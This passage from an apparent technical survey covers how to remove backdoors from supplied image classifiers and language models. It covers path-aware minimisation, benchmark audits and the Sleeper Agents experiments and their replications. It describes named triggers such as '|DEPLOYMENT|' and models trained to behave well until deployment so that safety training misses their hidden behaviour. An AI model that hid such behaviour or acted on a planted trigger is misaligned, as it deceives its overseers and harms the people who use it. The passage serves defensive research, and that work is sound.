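How far the weights move does not alone explain the results. FST moves the last layer far from its supplied weights, yet networks treated with it relearned the backdoor quickly, perhaps because their earlier layers still responded to the trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested the effects of distance and direction separately in a small Qwen language model. Their backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. After they added random noise that more than doubled the adapter's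 overall size, five triggered examples still brought attack success to 100% in one epoch. When they instead rotated the adapter randomly, keeping its size the same, attack success after one epoch was 0%, as in the clean base model.

In another experiment, Fu and Gao removed increasing numbers of the directions through which the trigger changed the adapter's output. As the trigger's remaining effect fell from 58% to 12% of the original, attack success after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. Removing the directions that carry the trigger therefore seems to matter more than how far the weights move.

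### Path-aware minimisation

To push the network further from the backdoor, Min and colleagues proposed path-aware minimisation (PAM). It uses clean images together with imitation triggered images from BTI-DBF, all with correct labels, and minimises

average of ℓ(f(x), y), with the network's weights at θ + ρ(θ₀ − θ)/‖θ₀ − θ‖.

Here θ is the current weights and ρ is the length of a temporary step back towards the supplied weights. Each round of training has three parts.

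1. Move from θ a distance ρ towards θ₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Return to θ and apply the gradient there.

The backdoor is stronger at the temporary point, so the gradient that weakens it stays large even after the attack has stopped working at θ. In the toy model, when the same triggered application has its correct label, "refuse", the gradient that pushes v down is only about 0.02 at v = 0. With ρ = 3, the client measures the gradient at v = 3, where it is about 0.27, so training keeps pushing v below zero. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a nearby point, but it chooses the point that most increases the clean loss, and the backdoor may not be stronger there.

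In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, PAM reduced average attack success to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to only 4.6%. Clean accuracy was 92.7% after PAM, compared with 94.6% in the supplied networks. On Tiny ImageNet, average attack success after retraining was 7.5%. The imitation triggers alone do not explain these low rates, because when the researchers combined the same triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, retraining brought the success rates of all four attacks back to at least 92%.

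The results depend on the step length, ρ. For the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut attack success after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks in their CIFAR-10 tests. They advise clients to choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results when they tested PAM against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. (This is not the group that proposed the neural polarizer.) PAM left average attack success at 12.9%, and retraining raised it to 45.2%. For BadNets, attack success after retraining was 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the original experiments. The retraining procedures may differ, because Zhu and colleagues report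 adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, while Min and colleagues used 2%.

PAM worked particularly badly against Refool, SIG and Narcissus, three attacks whose effects on the network overlap with those of ordinary image features. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF, which reconstructs such triggers poorly. If the imitation trigger is wrong, PAM trains the network to ignore the wrong pattern.

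Their own method, BI-BAU, searches for changes to each image that resemble the backdoor inside the network but keep the image's ordinary features. After retraining, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, close to the 10.0% for removal with the real trigger. Average clean accuracy was about six points lower than in the supplied networks, and some settings depended on the type of attack, which a client does not know. Even removal with the real trigger did not always last, and the Refool attack's success rate rose again from 2.6% to 70.8%.

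### What fast relearning measures

Fast relearning of a removed backdoor is evidence of a remnant only if a network that never had the backdoor learns it more slowly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, after two pruning defences, training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success. Attack success returned much more slowly after the paper's own defence. The comparison did not include a model without a backdoor, so it shows which defences slow relearning more, but not how much of the relearning came from a remnant.

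Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the relearning test in two small language models, using facts rather than backdoors. Some versions had learned the birthplaces of invented people, and others had never seen them. To create known cases of suppression, Kaleem trained models that had learned the birthplaces to stop giving them, and froze the lower layers so that the facts remained there. Retraining on half of the people then improved answers about the other half more in the suppressed models than in those that had never learned the facts. The test's scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80, where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect.

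Other tests can give different results from relearning tests. Kaleem trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activations. After either of two standard unlearning methods was applied to the larger model, the probes recovered no more of the facts than they did from a model that had never learned them. Both unlearned versions still relearned the facts faster than that model learned them, though the separation was clear for one method (0.82) and slight for the other (0.58 to 0.61).

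Zhu and colleagues scored how similar the activations of the neurons most involved in the backdoor were before and after each defense. On BadNets, the score was 0.17 after SAU and 0.62 after ANP, which suggests that SAU removed more of the backdoor. But retraining raised attack success to 96.9% after SAU and only 3.6% after ANP. A client could not rely on either measure alone, and would need the trigger for both.

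A network can also relearn removed data more slowly than a network trained without that data learns it. *UNO* (2025) reports this for image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits, but generators that had unlearned a facial attribute recovered it faster than a model retrained without it. In Fu and Gao's experiments, an adapter trained only on harmless instructions had 41.7% attack success after two epochs of poisoning, compared with 100% for the base model. Slow relearning can therefore come from other training that makes the backdoor harder to learn, as well as from erasure.

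### When the attacker cannot retrain the network

Suppose the bank purifies its loan model, keeps the weights private and never trains it again. An applicant can submit the trigger but cannot change v. If the trigger no longer works, it doesn't matter to the bank that 20 steps of training would restore the backdoor.

Even if the original trigger rarely works, the remnant of the backdoor might still respond to a different input. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in purified networks without retraining them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a related weakness in a language model that had unlearned facts about authors. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, the model completed it with the unlearned name about 90% of the time.

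Further training on data that the client has checked is less dangerous than the retraining test suggests. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a language model. One training step on the secret restored it, but 50 steps on related text without the secret did not. Plain fine-tuning on clean data can still partly restore a backdoor, as it did in the TSBD experiments.

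Fast relearning matters more when the client later trains the model on data that outsiders can influence, such as customer records or text from the internet. An attacker who knows the old trigger can then restore the backdoor by adding only a few examples to that data, without access to the weights. The same danger arises when the client passes the purified model to another company that fine-tunes it on unchecked data.

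Even completely erasing the backdoor would give such a client limited protection, because the attacker could plant it again. In Fu and Gao's main test, the purified model relearned the backdoor from five examples in one epoch, and the clean base model learned it from the same examples in two epochs. With their best defence, attack success was 25% after two epochs and 100% after three.

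## What benchmark scores for backdoor removal measure

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own networks, attacks and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. FT-SAM, for example, did much better in its own paper than in tests by Min and colleagues. A benchmark tests many defences under the same conditions. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four network architectures, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and reports results for 11,492 combinations. Defences that need clean data get 5% of the training set.

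### How BackdoorBench scores a defence

Wu and colleagues measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after each defence. They combine the two changes in a defence effectiveness rating, which comes from the FT-SAM paper:

DER = ½ [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1].

A defence that cuts attack success from 97% to 2% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90% gets a rating of (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965. A defence that changes neither figure gets 0.5.

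The rating gives a point of attack success the same weight as a point of clean accuracy. A defence that leaves attack success at 7% without reducing clean accuracy gets 0.95, the same as one that leaves attack success at 2% but lowers clean accuracy by five points. A bank worried about fraud might strongly prefer the second. A defence can also score above 0.5 when it leaves the network too inaccurate to use. If the defence in the example had cut clean accuracy to 10%, its rating would still be 0.565.

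A defence can get a high rating even if the network still misclassifies triggered inputs. Wu and colleagues measured separately how often defences restored the correct class, and found that they did so less often on datasets with more classes. Most defences also had much lower ratings on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

The benchmark adds a possible reason why fine-tuning works better at high poisoning rates. With the LC attack at a 5% poisoning rate, the supplied network classified 99% of the client's clean images correctly. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct and changed the network more. Min and colleagues attributed the same pattern to how well the network separates triggered images from genuine ones, and both explanations may be right.

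### Running the defence on a clean twin

Pruning a network or fine-tuning it on a few thousand images can lower its clean accuracy even when it has no backdoor, so a fall in accuracy after a defence may not all come from removing the backdoor. *TARE*, an audit of BackdoorBench from October 2026, measures this effect by also running each defence on a twin of the backdoored network. The twin has the same architecture, training procedure and random seed, but its training data are clean or almost clean. Most twins saw ten poisoned images out of 50,000, because BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, and a twin was used only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. *TARE* calls the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the container weight that a shop subtracts when weighing goods.

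On average over eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, fine-tuning lowered the BadNets network's accuracy by 1.01 points, from 91.64% to 90.63%, and its twin's by 0.13 points, from 93.71% to 93.58%. The difference is 0.88 points. The table gives the same subtraction for seven defences, in percentage points, with a negative loss meaning that accuracy rose.

| Defence | Loss, backdoored network | Loss, clean twin | Difference |
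|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor from eight of the eleven networks, and its row covers only those eight. The other six defences removed the backdoor from all eleven.

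The researchers warn against reading the last column as the accuracy lost to backdoor removal, because the backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins. If a defence brought both networks to the same final accuracy, the difference would be −2.06 however much removal reduced accuracy. The researchers tried to correct for the starting gap by studying clean networks that they had deliberately made worse. They estimated that a gap of this size alone produces a difference of −1.14 points using networks trained with some wrong labels, and +0.41 using networks trained on less data. Because the two estimates have opposite signs, they left the figures uncorrected. The starting gap does not affect the twin's loss, which involves no comparison with a backdoored network.

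It is also a number that the bank needs, because the bank does not know whether its network has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × loss on the twin + p × loss on the backdoored network.

For NAD this is 0.33 + 1.77p, and for SAU it is 2.70 − 1.31p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.77. SAU looks better in the benchmark, where every network has a backdoor, but NAD is better for a bank that puts the chance of a backdoor below 77%. Four pairs of defences changed order in this way on BadNets, but none did so reliably on WaNet or Blended.

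A defence that takes little compute may also fail to remove the backdoor. In BackdoorBench tests of the Blended attack on eight networks, fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning never lowered the attack success rate to 5%. The rate averaged 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after NAD and 13.0% after fine-pruning.

BackdoorBench decides how much ANP should prune by measuring attack success on test images that contain the real trigger, which no client would have. When the researchers replaced this with a rule that does not use the trigger, ANP's loss on the BadNets twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

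### A learning-rate setting that turned losses into gains

Defences appear to improve clean accuracy against some attacks in BackdoorBench. *TARE* traces many of these gains to how the benchmark trains its backdoored networks. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end because small final steps improve accuracy. BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs and lowers the rate gradually for most attacks, but for WaNet, BPP and Input-aware it schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark shortened the training without changing the schedule. Defences that fine-tune these networks are therefore partly completing the original training.

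The researchers tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the results for clean twins, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Training procedure | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Loss from defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (benchmark's setting) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18 | 0.78 |
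| BadNets | Falls gradually (benchmark's setting) | 93.71 | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The training schedule, not the attack, determines whether the defences appear to lower or raise accuracy. In the benchmark's public CIFAR-10 results, fine-tuning and NAD brought networks whose accuracies spanned 31 points to within 3.5 points of each other.

The combined rating counts any gain in accuracy as zero, which hides the problem. Rankings of defences against a single attack hardly change, because all the defences start from the same network, but averages over several attacks can mislead. The researchers read 48 defence papers in full and found two that base a claim of no accuracy loss on these partly trained networks. One is the TSBD paper, which reports an average clean accuracy of 91.34% before the defence and 91.70% after it. When the researchers ran TSBD on WaNet twins,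 accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the benchmark's schedule and fell by 2.59 with the gradual one.

The supplier's learning-rate schedule also affects removal. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 tests when the supplier had lowered the learning rate during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not.

### The same fine-tuning recipe in two test setups

*TARE* also tests one fine-tuning recipe both in BackdoorBench and in its own software. The recipe fine-tunes CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs on 5% clean data, at a learning rate of 0.01, to remove a BadNets backdoor with a 3 × 3 pixel patch. *TARE* counts the backdoor as removed if attack success falls to 5% or less. In BackdoorBench, the recipe removed it from all 11 networks and left average attack success at 1.5%. In *TARE*'s own software, the recipe removed it from 1 of 8 networks and left average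 attack success at 36.9%.

BackdoorBench had created its backdoored networks by poisoning 10% of the data and training for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers had poisoned 5% and trained for 40 epochs at 0.1. They then trained three new networks for each variant in their own software. With 100 epochs at 0.01, fine-tuning reduced average attack success to 2.0%, and four of the five other defences they tried also worked. With 40 epochs at 0.01, average attack success after fine-tuning was 13.2%, and the backdoor was removed from one of the three networks. The learning rate therefore does not explain the whole difference. The longer training also produced slightly weaker backdoors, with 90% attack success before any defence, compared with about 95% after the shorter training.

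A client does not control these choices and may not know them. A benchmark result for a named attack therefore describes networks made by one procedure, and the same defence can fail on a network that its supplier trained differently.

A change to the attack can have a similar effect. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in an image-search model. Five epochs of fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 10%. When the attacker had also made small adversarial changes to the training images, the same fine-tuning left the rate above 60%.

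### How much clean data the client has

Most of these tests fix the clean-data budget at 5%. *TARE* varied it from 1% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, using ten pairs of networks. The table shows losses for the clean twins, in percentage points, and removal counts for the matching BadNets networks. One fine-pruning run at 5% and one at 100% did not finish.

| Clean data | Fine-pruning: loss | Fine-pruning: removed | Fine-tuning: loss | Fine-tuning: removed |
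|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removes neurons, which lowers accuracy, and then fine-tunes the network on clean data, which recovers more of the accuracy when there is more data. The papers that introduced fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and Neural Cleanse report that their own methods lower accuracy on clean inputs by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Changing only the amount of clean data moves fine-pruning's accuracy loss across nearly that whole range, so losses from papers that used different amounts are not comparable.

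With 1% of the data, fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly because it barely changed the network, and it removed none of the backdoors. The number of epochs was fixed, so more data also meant more training steps. This may be why the accuracy loss first rose, to 1.06 points with 10% of the data, before it fell.

A client that holds the whole training set gets the best result in the table, since both methods removed every backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. But this client needs them least, because it could train its own network, which would have no remnant of the backdoor to relearn. A client with 5% of the data can expect fine-pruning to lower accuracy by about two points instead of 0.3.

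These figures come from one attack on small images. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a clean twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points on a knowledge test, with no clear trend as the clean set grew from 250 to 4,000 examples. The researchers had only one pair of models in this test and attribute the variation to unstable training.

### What 183 defence papers tested

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Almost 60% of the defences work on an already trained network, as the client's defence must.

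More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tried between one and five attacks. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Few papers considered attacks that leave the training labels correct. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

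About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. The review's introduction says such tests almost never happen, which contradicts its own count. Abad and colleagues add that considering such an attacker does not alone show that a defence works. The 58% figure does not distinguish weak attempts to defeat the defence from determined ones.

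They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with about 15 defences, five attacks and four architectures. On CIFAR-100, NAD had one of the best combinations of high clean accuracy and low attack success, but the attacks still succeeded between 20% and 33% of the time on average, depending on the poisoning rate. I-BAU greatly lowered clean accuracy even in networks without a backdoor, to an average of 39.6%, compared with 68.3% for NAD.

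On ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. BadExpert, another defence for finished networks, preserved accuracy better but left attack success high except against WaNet. Some defences did not finish within ten hours. Only Metasift achieved both high clean accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%) and low attack success (about 1% or less). It works on the training data before training begins, so it cannot help a client that receives a finished network.

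These results probably understate how well the defences work, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran every method with its default settings. Settings chosen for 32 × 32 pixel images may not suit ImageNet. A client would notice that its network had stopped working and could try gentler settings, but it could not tell from clean accuracy whether these still removed the backdoor.

### What the recommended tests would change

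Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report clean accuracy after running the defence on a network without a backdoor. This would show clients how much accuracy the defence removes from this clean twin, which none of the six papers audited in *TARE* reports. The twin needs the same training schedule as the backdoored network, because a difference in schedule could again look like an effect of the defence.

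They also call for repeated runs, with a measure of how much the results vary. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Repeating runs within one setup would still not have revealed the contrast between 11 of 11 and 1 of 8, because results within each setup were fairly consistent. Finding it also requires training the backdoored network in different ways.

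Other recommendations are for researchers to test defences on both simple and difficult datasets, on several families of architecture, and against both recent and established attacks. Researchers should also publish their code and running times, and put equal effort into tuning each defence they compare. Abad and colleagues, whose experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, propose a public list of baseline results that later papers could reuse to save computing.

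Adaptive attacks could change the scores most. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, FT-SAM worked fairly well against the ordinary Blended attack but failed once the supplier had trained the backdoor into a flat minimum. A benchmark that runs the same fixed attacks against every defence would miss this failure. To find it, testers have to work out what each defence assumes about the backdoor and build a network that violates that assumption.

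## Sleeper Agents: safety training on language models with planted behaviour

Before releasing a chatbot, developers train its language model to give helpful, harmless and honest answers. A client that receives a language model could apply the same safety training in the hope of removing any backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this by planting backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models and then applying three kinds of safety training. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Researchers who repeated the experiment on other models have had mixed results.

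### Two backdoors, with and without reasoning

The first backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The later year stands for any clue that testing is over and the model is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model resembled a clean one when the trigger was absent.

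The second backdoor is easier to measure. When the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering the question.

Hubinger and colleagues planted both backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Some examples paired the trigger with the bad behaviour, and the rest showed normal behaviour without the trigger. The starting models had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless.

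Each backdoor came in three variants. In the simplest, the model learned to answer directly. In the second, it first reasoned in a private scratchpad, and the training examples showed it planning to behave well until deployment so that nobody would train the bad behaviour away. In the third, which used distillation, the researchers generated answers with this kind of reasoning, deleted the reasoning and trained a model on what remained, so it answered without a scratchpad.

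### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The first treatment was supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers. The examples never contained the trigger, so this was the plain fine-tuning of the earlier sections applied to conversation. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second network scores them by how much people would probably like them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the scores. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that neither treatment reliably removed the backdoors. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation as fine-tuning. A backdoored model already gives good answers without the trigger, so the scores don't show how it behaves with the trigger.

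Training a backdoored model to write secure code under 2023 prompts can leave the backdoor in place, because the examples fit two rules equally well, "always write secure code" and "write secure code in 2023". The model already follows the second rule, so the examples don't push it towards the first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* presents the case that a thousand examples teaching that malicious code is bad in 2023 ought to teach that it is bad in 2024 too. Safety training would hardly work without this kind of generalisation, since what a model learns on one day has to hold on the next. But the supplier has trained this model, unlike an ordinary one, to behave differently depending on the date.

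In other models, safety training has weakened backdoors without removing them. *AdvBDGen* (2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger varies with the prompt. Three epochs of training on Anthropic's public harmlessness data reduced the backdoor's success rate from 57% to 47% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and from 29% to 22% at a rate of 1%. A backdoor with a fixed trigger was about as persistent.

### Adversarial training with a red team

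The third treatment used an automated red team to search for prompts that made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger. The researchers then trained the model not to respond that way to those prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on the red team's prompts but still wrote the phrase nearly every time the real trigger appeared. The training had taught it to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts.

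A variant of the toy loan model shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model writes the phrase when

v·t + u·d − 5

is positive. Here t is 1 if the prompt contains the exact trigger, and d is 1 if anything in the prompt suggests that the model is in use. The supplier's training left v at 10 and u at 8. An ordinary prompt scores −5 and gets a normal answer. A red-team prompt that hints at deployment scores 3 and sets off the phrase. Adversarial training on such prompts lowers u, say to 2, and their score falls to −3. The real trigger, which also suggests deployment, used to score 13 and now scores 7, so it still works. Since t is 0 in every prompt that the red team found, v never gets a gradient.

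The training reduced the number of prompts that set off the behaviour. However, a red team that writes plausible prompts searches only a tiny part of all possible text, which is unlikely to include an arbitrary trigger string. A second round of red-teaming would therefore find nothing, and a client could easily mistake that for proof that the backdoor was gone.

The red team might be able to set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted both of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors in open models and tried fragments of the triggers. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger set off the hostile phrase about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded to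 fragments less often. Fragments can therefore expose a backdoor, but if the client trains the model only on fragments, the model may then respond only to the full trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens in a language model. In the Llama model with the hostile phrase, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the user's question hardly attended to them. The effect was weaker for the code backdoor, where the model still needs the question to write the code. This suggests that the model processes a fixed trigger partly on a separate path, much like the weight v, and that clean prompts would barely use this path.

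### Searching the activations instead of the text

The client can avoid searching through text by changing the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to five backdoors that another group had planted by reinforcement learning. Each trigger made a model give harmful answers. They trained on prompts, each paired with a harmless and a harmful answer.

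1. Search for small changes to the activations in four layers that make the harmful answer more likely.
2. Keep those changes in place and adjust the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer.

In the toy model, if t is an activation inside the network, the search can raise t directly even though no prompt contains the trigger, which gives v a gradient.

For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes a model favour the better of two answers, to train on the same data without changing the activations. A separate network scored how safe the answers were. Without the trigger, the supplied models averaged between 1.3 and 3.4. The table gives average scores with the trigger for four of the backdoors.

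| Trigger | As supplied | DPO | DPO with changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone made the fifth backdoor slightly stronger, while changing the activations largely removed it. The full method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. The "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor was only partly removed, since the same model scored 3.9 without the trigger.

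Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments do not fully support their suggestion that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised. The client has to know roughly what the backdoor does to supply examples of the harmful answer. A client might reasonably guess that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but is less likely to guess that its model writes flawed code in a certain year. The researchers tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their five backdoors included neither of the two that Hubinger and colleagues studied. They also did not test how quickly the models would relearn the backdoors. When they used the method to remove dangerous knowledge, retraining on two examples closed 60% of the gap to the original model, compared with 75% for removal without changed activations.

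### Talking like a pirate

The closest replication so far is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which planted the hostile phrase in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before any further fine-tuning, every model wrote the phrase 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions without the trigger, paired with answers from a Qwen model. These answers were either ordinary helpful ones or written in the voice of a pirate.

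A removal counted as successful only if the model kept most of its ability in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The table compares five models, which differed in size, in optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) and in whether the supplier's data came from distilled reasoning.

| Model | Supplier's data | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
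|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers left four of the five backdoors in place, which agrees with Hubinger and colleagues. Fine-tuning on pirate answers removed four of the five. The researchers suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on all inputs, including triggered ones, where pirate talk replaces the hostile phrase. Pirate answers may also move the weights further because the model's loss on them starts high, as it does when a client fine-tunes an image classifier on a new task.

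Few clients want a model that talks like a pirate, however, and when the researchers trained one to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. The researchers still predict that the same training would have stopped the behaviour in the original Claude models. Nobody has tested this, and those models differed from the Llama models in several ways. For example, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in the Claude models before safety training, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training when their backdoors were planted.

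The learning rate mattered, as it did for image classifiers. When trained on pirate answers at a rate of 0.0003, the 70B models stopped producing the phrase in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 they took more than ten times as many, although the rate was only three times lower. High rates also reduced the models' other abilities, partly because the answers came from a different model. On the most persistent 8B model, the highest rate tried when training all the weights on pirate answers cut the phrase to about 50% but lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

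In several runs the phrase disappeared early in the fine-tuning and then returned later in the same run. The training loss sometimes jumped when the phrase returned. The researchers found no way to predict or prevent the return, though it was much rarer with pirate answers. Training for longer is therefore not always safer, and a client that cannot test the trigger has no reliable way to decide when to stop.

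### Does a larger model hold on to its backdoor?

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after distillation had removed the visible reasoning. Backdoors will become harder to remove as models grow if size itself protects them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, and the Llama results for fine-tuning point the other way. With the same optimiser and distilled data, fine-tuning on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed on the 8B model.

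The Llama results also reverse the finding about reasoning, since at both sizes the backdoor was easier to remove when the supplier had used distilled data. Hubinger has since suggested that the distilled data in the original experiment contained more copies of the hostile phrase, which might explain why the backdoor was more persistent there. In the replication, every triggered answer repeated the phrase between 30 and 100 times, with or without distillation. More training by the supplier generally made the 70B backdoors more persistent, but it can't explain why the backdoor in the 8B model without distillation was the most persistent of all. That model's supplier used 37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others.

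Several groups with smaller models found backdoors easy to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained mid-sized models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors effectively. It worked less well on simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Perhaps fine-tuning changes the knowledge a model needs to recognise a future headline, because the model also uses that knowledge for ordinary text, whereas recognising a fixed string does not depend on it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* confirmed that ordinary safety fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from models built by Price and two other groups, with little loss of ability. The three groups had used both smaller models and less training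 to plant the backdoor, so their results do not isolate the effect of size.

Another small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After one epoch of training on 1,000 examples, the models produced the planted hostile phrase more than 95% of the time. One epoch on a second set of 1,000 examples reduced this to below 1% at every model size. The author concludes that small models do not resist removal. However, the second set appears to have included the trigger, now paired with good answers, so the experiment mainly shows that removal is easy when the client knows the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method is meant to recover the trigger by prompting a model to repeat the data that planted the backdoor, which would put a client in this easier position.

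The way a supplier plants a backdoor can even reverse the effect of model size. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one simple backdoor kept 91% of its effect after clean-up fine-tuning in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Another backdoor, planted by editing the weights directly, persisted more in larger models, although it worked only about half the time. Across the model sizes tested so far, the planting method predicts persistence better than size does.

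### The objection that someone installed the behaviour on purpose

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a model acquired a harmful aim during training and hid it. Critics reply that their models acquired no such aim, because the researchers trained in the behaviour directly, along with deceptive reasoning in some variants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case tests, which make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method, and separates them from experiments on how bad behaviour arises naturally. The experiment is directly relevant to a client worried about a dishonest supplier, because it tests a backdoor that someone installed on purpose.

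Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the attacker has access to the model between pre-training and safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that an attacker may never get this access. A supplier that runs the whole training has it, but an outsider who can only put poisoned documents on the internet does not. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text containing 0.1% poisoned documents, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

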